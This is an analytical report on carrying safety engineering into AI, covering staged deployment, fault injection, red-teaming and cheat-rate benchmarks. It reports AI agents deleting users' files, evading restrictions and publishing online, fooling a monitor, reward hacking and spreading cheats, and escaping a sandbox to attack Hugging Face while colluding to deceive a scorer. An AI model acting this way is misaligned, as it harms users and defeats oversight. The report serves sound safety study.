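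Safeguards against biological weapons are a better example of foresight without prior accidents. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, and before release it added safeguards that can interrupt a dangerous answer while the model is writing it. If nobody uses the models to cause a disaster, that alone will not show whether the safeguards worked or whether nobody capable tried.

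A company can foresee a hazard and still fail to prevent it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI tested whether the models would overwrite users' data and trained them to avoid it. OpenAI also warned in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for, though it still did so rarely. Within days of the release, developers complained that it had irreversibly deleted their files.

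Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer, Thibault Sottiaux, who described "a handful of reports", most involving people who had given the model full access to their computer and switched off the protections. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder for temporary use, but mistakenly deleted the real one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said this should not happen even with the protections off and began adding safeguards.

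The system card described the general behaviour but did not identify the particular mistake that deleted people's files, so a reader could count the failure as either predicted or missed. The hospital studies and the driverless-car recalls raised the same difficulty.

### How far safety engineering carries over

Some of what engineers learned from aircraft and reactors applies poorly to AI models. Khlaaf objects to using FMEA on these models because the method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. A model's failures, like those of other software, come from how its developers made it. Engineers have no table of failure rates for a model's parts, so they can't calculate its overall risk the way they do for a reactor with PRA.

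Khlaaf recommends methods that start from the whole system and its hazards, such as STPA, and wants developers to define an operational design domain for each use of a model. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters can analyse that use, but the approach is much less useful to a company that sells a chatbot for every purpose.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) shows how to analyse risks without understanding a model's interior, by listing what can go wrong at each point where a person and an AI system exchange information. In its invented example, an AI system recommends landing orders to an air traffic controller. If the recommendations change too often or take too long to understand, the controller might start ignoring them, or accept them without understanding them. Larwood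 and colleagues have not compared such a list with real incidents, and they describe checking whether an operational design domain is right as an open research question.

The lesson about independent safeguards also applies to AI models. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses one model to review another's work, would have caught the incident involving Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. It could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation, and it treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Safety engineers would recognise this as a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken claim had affected both the system and its safeguard.

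General-purpose AI models accumulate use far faster than aircraft do. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can produce a one-in-a-million failure on its first day. Its developer can restore the previous version within another day, while replacing a faulty part on every aircraft of a type takes months. Fast discovery helps only with failures that people can recognise and reverse. Users mostly gave good ratings to the version of GPT-4o that flattered them, so their ratings did not reveal the problem, and restoring an old model does not recover deleted files.

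Reliability growth is less certain for AI models than for rockets, because retraining a model can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, while replacing a bad valve leaves the rest of a rocket as it was. There is still some evidence of growth. Anthropic built a simulated exercise from its incidents and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so it is uncertain how well these figures predict what they would do to a real system.

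## Staged deployment

In staged deployment, developers release a product to a small group first and widen the release only if monitoring finds no serious problem. Any faults that testing missed are still in the product, but fewer people encounter them before somebody notices.

### How a staged release works

A company first divides its users into groups, which software engineers call rings. For each ring it decides what to measure, how long to watch and what result would stop the release. It then gives the new version to the smallest ring, compares the measurements with the thresholds, and either moves on to the next ring or withdraws the version. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft does this for its Office programs:

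| Ring | Users | Usual length | Condition for widening the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogfood": the product's developers and staff volunteers | Fewer than 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the new feature, and crashes and similar measures worsen by no more than about 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same limit on crashes, and no drop in use of the product |
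| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature's own measures improve and no others worsen |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The gains outweigh any losses |

Microsoft used to compare each ring before and after a release. Crash counts vary with weekdays and holidays, so this comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 10 per cent or more. Xia and colleagues recommend running an A/B test in every ring instead, so that the weekday affects both groups equally. The number of users needed in each group is then roughly

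$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{(\Delta\mu)^2}$$

where *μ* is the average of the measure, *σ* its standard deviation and Δ the smallest relative change the company wants to detect. If *σ* equals *μ*, detecting a 10 per cent change takes 1,600 users in each group, a 3 per cent change about 18,000 and a 0.5 per cent change 640,000. Small rings can therefore reveal only large problems.

Waiting longer improves detection only a little. In Office's first ring, a week was enough to detect a 10 per cent change in one crash measure. A second week added only about 20 per cent more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8 per cent. If a measure worsens dramatically, the system can shut the release down automatically.

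Xia and colleagues worked on the Microsoft team that provides the platform for these tests, so they are well informed but not neutral about how well the method works.

### Comparison with drug trials

Drug companies also test in stages. Typically, a few dozen people take a new drug in the first phase, up to several hundred in the second, and several hundred to a few thousand in the third. Serious harm at any stage can stop the process, as in Microsoft's rings. The later phases usually compare patients with a control group.

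The number of people exposed rises much more abruptly when a drug is approved than when software is released in stages. A drug may go from 3,000 trial patients to a million customers without another formal stage, while a software company can add stages of 30,000 and 300,000. The company can also withdraw a faulty version within hours, whereas a drug can't be removed from the bodies of patients who have taken it. But drug trials last long enough to show some harms that a two-week software stage would miss, and their participants have agreed to take part.

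Just Security calls drug regulation an imperfect model for the most advanced AI systems because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula that scientists can test. A drug also stays the same from one trial phase to the next, whereas developers often update an AI model, its instructions or its tools between stages.

### A fault that harms one user in 10,000

Suppose a product has a million users and a fault that will harm one in 10,000 of them. Releasing it to everyone at once would harm about 100 people. A first stage of 10,000 users would harm one person on average, and the chance that it harms at least one, and so reveals the fault, is

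$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A first stage of 30,000 raises the chance to 95 per cent, as the 3/*p* rule implies, and harms three people on average.

The smaller stage still has a 37 per cent chance of showing nothing, in which case the company releases the fault to everybody. Counting both outcomes, the average number harmed is about 37. An intermediate stage reduces this greatly. The table assumes that the company stops at the end of the first stage in which anyone comes to harm:

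| | Fault harms 1 in 10,000 | Fault harms 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing among the first 10,000 users | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of appearing among the first 30,000 | 95% | 3% |
| Chance of appearing among the first 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| Average harmed if everyone gets it at once | 100 | 1 |
| Average harmed if 10,000 get it first, then everyone | 37 | 0.99 |
| Average harmed if 10,000 get it, then 100,000, then everyone | 4.3 | 0.91 |

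Staging hardly helps with the one-in-a-million fault, because the fault has only a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in the first stage. This is a serious limitation when a single failure can do great harm, such as an airliner crash or an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. It matters little if the fault just freezes a screen, since a full release would affect only about one person.

These figures also hold only if one harmed user is enough to reveal the fault. A fault that only makes a common problem slightly more common, as the drug did by causing a few extra heart attacks, would probably go unnoticed even in a stage of 100,000 users.

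### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

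CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February, the company had added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. A definition file listed 21 inputs for it, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. One rule in the new file required Falcon to check the 21st input, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

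CrowdStrike ran manual tests, 12 automated test cases and a stress test on the new detection method, and several earlier files for it had worked on customers' machines. But in all of these, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing 21st input. A separate validator program approved the July file because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs. The earlier files' success therefore did not show that the July file would work. Ariane 4's flights similarly could not reveal the fault that destroyed Ariane 5, because they never produced the velocity that triggered it.

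The company had not staged the release of these files. A machine that received the faulty one crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of the relevant kind of communication, so releasing it to 100 machines first would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The company used such files to respond quickly to attackers, so a two-week trial would have been too slow, but even a short first stage would have been enough to reveal this fault.

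CrowdStrike now releases each file to successive rings of machines, monitoring each ring before moving to the next, and lets customers choose when and where to receive updates. It also made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, made its build tools check the number of inputs, and added tests that put something other than a wildcard in every field. Any of the last three measures could have caught or contained the fault without crashing any customer's machine. The outage therefore strongly supports staging, but it is poor evidence that such faults can be found only in operation.

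### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, learns from its use, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. If AI jumps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers should treat today's systems with great caution as practice for that moment, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld the language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now holds the second view. It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and that the company may limit riskier models to trusted users.

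Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The staging arithmetic partly supports his objection, because a first stage without harm is weak evidence about rare disasters.

Critics also object that the public becomes the test population without consent. A patient in a drug trial signs a consent form, knows that the drug is experimental and can leave at any time. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not know that the developer is still finding out how it behaves, and anyone the user then harms never agreed to take part. Defenders can reply that every release exposes people to undiscovered faults, and that staging exposes fewer people. This is a good defence of staging a release,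 but it doesn't settle whether the product was ready to be released.

Asking for volunteers would largely answer the objection as it applies to users, but not to bystanders. It would also make the results less reliable, because volunteers differ from everyone else.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports one part of the company's argument better than another. During limited use by employees, the model looked for ways around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen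 no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is a good example of how a small first stage can help with the model deployed in it. But despite years of experience with earlier models, OpenAI had not designed adequate tests for this one. Limiting the number of users also did not fully contain the model, which in one case got around its restrictions and published work on a public website.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

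On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The first users were 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release similar models once it had safeguards against misuse.

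Anthropic's staged deployment had a different purpose from a Microsoft ring. Anthropic had already identified the main hazard, attackers using the model to break into systems, and wanted defenders to repair their software first. Its partners could show how well the model found flaws, but security teams working on their own code reveal little about how criminals would try to misuse the model.

The second stage began on June 2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining, including power, water and healthcare providers, which were largely missing from the first group. By then, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards.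 A cautious developer can therefore give defenders some extra time, but how much depends partly on its competitors.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the launch came less than three months after the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

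Anthropic said the safeguards were now robust enough. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, and most about biology or chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the diverted requests were harmless. Selected cyber defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

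As a result, users stay divided by how much the company trusts them instead of moving in stages towards equal access. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work.

### Government access before release

In the US, staged deployment of the most capable models may now begin with government access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Just Security. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability,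 and the government can help choose the partners who get early access. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing.

In practice, deployment has been less voluntary than the text suggests. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both until July 1. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law or published rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

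Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many dangerous capabilities or faults this stage has caught. The order's tests concern hacking, so a model that flatters users or deletes their files could pass them.

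### Failures that staging misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any stage lasts. Microsoft's later deployment rings usually run for two to four weeks, while serious safety problems with new drugs often emerge years after approval. In both staged deployments and drug trials, adding more people does not make up for a short test.

Other harms depend on how many people use the product at once. Suppose a new version of a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street to avoid a traffic jam. The app seems to work when 1 per cent of 2,000 drivers have the new version, because only 20 extra cars use the street, but the street jams when all 2,000 have it. Some failures occur only when two particular users interact, and a stage with 1 per cent of users contains only about one in 10,000 of the possible pairs. Attackers also have less reason to study a product that few people use.

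The first users may not resemble later ones. If a fault harms one in 100 people who use a screen reader, and 1 per cent of all users do, it harms one user in 10,000 overall. A first stage of 10,000 randomly chosen users then has a 63 per cent chance of showing the fault. If the first stage is instead 10,000 volunteers, and screen readers are only a tenth as common among them, the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

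Even within a ring, feedback from the people who comment can mislead a company. In 2017, Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android phones and tablets, and most volunteers who gave feedback liked it. Measurements showed that engagement had risen only among people who edited documents, about 30 per cent of the group, and had fallen among those who only read them. Microsoft redesigned the feature. With the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later rolled back, the measurements themselves were misleading, because users' approval was part of the problem.

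The partners who previewed GPT-5.6 may have been unrepresentative too. They had the model for at least 12 days, yet the complaints about deleted files came after the general release. Most of the affected users had switched off the model's protections, something a company's security staff might well have forbidden.

Staged deployment also depends on being able to stop the rollout, but withdrawing a product does not always undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but it took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99 per cent of its Windows installations to be back online.

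Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the extreme case because anyone can then keep a copy, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can first offer the model as an online service and watch how people use it, but those users cannot retrain it as they could with the weights. OpenAI therefore says that before sharing a model's weights, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify it. They have to do this before release because they cannot recall published copies if they discover a dangerous modification later.

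## Red-teaming and deliberate fault injection

With a staged release, a company limits the damage while it waits for something to go wrong. Engineers can also cause failures on purpose. In fault injection, they disable or slow down part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the weaknesses this exposes.

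Red teams and fault-injection testers run the real system, while hazard analysts reason about a drawing or model of it. Testers can switch off the main unit to check whether the backup takes over, which an analyst may only assume. They also don't have to wait for rare conditions to arise in use. If a data centre fails once every three years, engineers who run a monthly drill rehearse 36 times for each real failure.

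### How Netflix breaks its own service

Netflix's streaming service consists of many smaller programs, including a bookmarks service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If the bookmarks service fails, the film should start from the beginning, a substitute response that engineers call a fallback. Fallbacks seldom run in normal use, so engineers have little evidence that they work. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites Yuan and colleagues' study of mishandled errors as a reason to test the conditions that trigger fallbacks.

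A Netflix program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, engineers act as if an entire Amazon region had failed and send its viewers to other regions. They experiment on the live service because they can't build a complete and exact copy of it. Some failures also arise only when programs interact. For example, one program may return a temporary error, which a second program stores and keeps passing on to others.

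*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system that makes the experiments more precise. To test the bookmarks fallback, the system would make the bookmarks service fail for a randomly chosen 1 per cent of users and use another 1 per cent, also chosen at random, as a control group. Each group would get its own small set of servers. The system would then compare how many people in each group managed to start a video, and stop the experiment early if the first group did much worse. Together, all experiments running at one time may affect at most 5 per cent of the traffic in any region.

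These experiments showed that some programs waited too long for others to reply, and that some optional services were more important than their owners had intended. In one case, engineers delayed replies by about 0.9 seconds. Waiting requests filled all the available slots, so the program rejected new ones. The program's time limit for replies was too long for that number of slots, so engineers shortened it. Neither setting was obviously wrong on its own, so someone checking them separately could easily have missed the problem.

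Some of the benefit came from analysis, before anyone injected a fault. To plan the experiments, the team collected settings that had been scattered across Netflix's systems. Seeing them side by side revealed several inconsistent waiting times.

### Does fault injection reduce outages?

The best-known evidence comes from September 20, 2015, when a fault in Amazon's database service disrupted many large websites. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) reports that other companies lost several hours of operation while Netflix lost only a few minutes, and credits Netflix's drills for the difference. *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) names Netflix among the customers that had problems.

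Netflix also ran its service in several Amazon regions, while some other companies used only one. Being able to send viewers to another region may explain much of the difference, though the drills gave engineers good reason to expect the switch to work. One outage can't separate the two effects. That would require comparing companies with similar backups, only some of which hold drills. The 2019 paper describes weaknesses that could have led to outages but gives no figure for how many outages the experiments prevented.

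Fault injection can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Cameron, in *Chaos Engineering*, describes how Chaos Monkey shut down a server that someone had configured by hand. Amazon automatically replaced it with one that lacked those settings, which caused an incident. An ordinary breakdown would have exposed the same weakness, perhaps at night. Hochstein (2018), in *What I’ve learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that an earlier tool for slowing down services was too dangerous to use, and warns that fault-injection code itself needs very good tests.

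Engineers still have to think of the right fault. In one Netflix experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure that engineers had not tested. The automated system also skips experiments predicted to hurt customers. It is therefore good at exposing misplaced confidence in a safeguard, but it doesn't explore weaknesses that engineers already know about.

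Fault-injection experiments can also miss failures that affect only a small group of users. Suppose one viewer in 1,000 has a certain brand of television, and an injected fault stops all of these televisions from playing videos. Total video starts fall by only 0.1 per cent. By the formula for A/B tests, with *σ* equal to *μ*, detecting this drop would take 16 million users in each group. If each group is 1 per cent of all users, Netflix would need 1.6 billion customers.

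*Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 academic and industry sources and concludes that fault injection complements ordinary testing but doesn't replace it. It recommends trying the riskiest experiments on a close copy of the system, although a copy may lack some of the complications of real use.

### How an AI red-team exercise works

The name "red-teaming" comes from war games in which Prussian officers used red pieces for the enemy. Computer security specialists later adopted the method, and AI developers took it from them.

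Organisers first decide which system to test, what counts as a failure, and how much access to give testers. For an AI agent, a model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, one failure might be revealing a customer's private data. Some testers see only what a customer would see, while others may get internal documents or a version without safeguards. Testers can be security experts, specialists in a subject such as biology, or members of the public. A person or another AI model then judges whether each attempt caused a failure.

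Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that an organisation should record each problem a red team finds, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not introduced new problems. They argue that without these steps the exercise is only for show. A good retest includes new attacks as well as the original ones, because a developer may have blocked only the wording that testers reported.

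### Two public competitions

In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents. According to Gray Swan (2025), the organisers hid the models' names, defined 44 harmful behaviours and awarded $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan held a similar competition in November 2026 and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests.

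| | March 8–April 6, 2025 | November 16–27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 22 | 26 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 5.7 million |
| Successful attempts | about 62,000 | 157,308 |
| Share that succeeded | 3.4% | 2.8% |

Zou, Lin and colleagues report that successful attacks in the 2025 competition led agents to break their instructions, for example by accessing data without permission. According to Towards AI, attacks succeeded against nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts. This fits the overall success rate of 3.4 per cent. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 29 per cent in ten attempts and 97 per cent in 100.

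The 2026 results show why a large group can find weaknesses that a small one misses. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, so a randomly chosen participant had a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing, and a random team of five had about a 22 per cent chance. Developers' own red teams are presumably more skilled than a random five, but they can still miss a weakness that only a few people know how to find. The totals don't show how many of these weaknesses the developers had already found.

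At least one attack succeeded against each of the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3 per cent, an attacker who made about 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, by the 3/*p* rule. Participants in this competition averaged more than 1,200 attempts each.

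### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, also measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the checks on a task instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

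The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and each variant runs five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over the scenarios. Selected results for the 20 models are:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
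| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the gap between the top and bottom of the table is convincing. Small gaps are not, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A model can score 4 per cent by always cheating in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The first pattern is a specific weakness that engineers might repair.

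The cheating rate in real use depends on how often each kind of situation arises:

$$r_{\text{use}} = \sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

Here *rᵢ* is how often the model cheats in situation *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of real tasks that involve it. The tracker gives each of its 25 scenarios the same weight, but nobody knows the real weights. Suppose one real task in 100 resembles the tracker's scenarios and a model cheats only on those tasks. A score of 62.8 per cent then means the model cheats on about one task in 160, and a score of 0.8 per cent means one in 12,500. If more real tasks resemble the scenarios, or if the model also cheats in other situations, the true rates will be higher.

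User reports can't establish how often each kind of failure occurs in operation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43 per cent of them as overeagerness and only 6 per cent as reward hacking. But the reports are unverified, nobody knows how many tasks they came from, and users can't report cheating they don't notice.

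Testers find it hard to count how often agents cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. UK AISI calls its own cheating figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

Reported rates of cheating on the hacking benchmark Cybench differ widely. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of records. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's tasks and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all records and the second only successes. Strict warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when warned.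 A rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore be badly wrong for a customer who uses different ones.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes its data, but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are realistic.

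### What a red-team result can show

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists in the version and set-up tested. Whether the weakness matters depends on who could exploit it and what harm would follow. One success is still enough to justify a closer look, whereas estimating the rate of everyday failures takes many observations.

An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. The 3/*p* rule applies when tests are a fair sample of use, but red-teamers choose their attempts. Ten thousand failed attacks of one kind are almost no evidence that another kind would fail. A clean result is more reassuring if the testers were skilled, had plenty of time and access, and found weaknesses planted to check their work. It is even weaker evidence if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

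Attackers' success rates don't estimate how often ordinary users will meet a failure. The 2.8 per cent in the November competition came from people who were trying to cause harmful behaviour. Most users never try, so they could meet failures far less often. The average also includes the 3,329 participants who never succeeded, so a skilled criminal could succeed far more often than it suggests. Nor is the number of successes the number of separate weaknesses, since one person can use the same weakness many times.

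Testers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things, so a second team helps most when it differs from the first, as with hazard lists. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of language models is in English, and that most company red-teamers know little about other languages and cultures, or about law or ethics. Hochstein describes a similar problem at Netflix, where the team's own rules of thumb limited which experiments the software could design.

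Results can also go out of date with the next release. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs on Gray Swan's test, over three times as often as the later Opus 5.5. A customer who relied on the older result would have been wrong about the newer model, and a later version could also be worse. Netflix's service changes hundreds of times a day, so its engineers repeat their experiments automatically.

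### Testing the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams focus too much on the model. A deployed agent also has tools, permissions, stored data, monitoring software and people who approve its actions. A model that occasionally follows a malicious instruction may do little harm if it can only draft emails, but a great deal if it can also make payments. A safe model can also become dangerous when someone connects it to a tool that reports success before an action has finished.

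A developer that tests AI agents only one at a time could badly underestimate how often they would cheat as a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat instead, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

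Something similar happened outside Vaid's experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this behaviour.

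Testing a whole system is slower and more expensive than testing a model, and the result applies mainly to that system. A developer can test the model and a few typical set-ups, but not every combination of tools and permissions that its customers might choose, so a hospital or bank that gives an agent new powers has to test its own system. Majumdar and colleagues want testers to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether AI is suitable for the task at all, and to continue until the organisation retires it. They also accept that testing before release can't anticipate every problem, so organisations still need to monitor the system in use.
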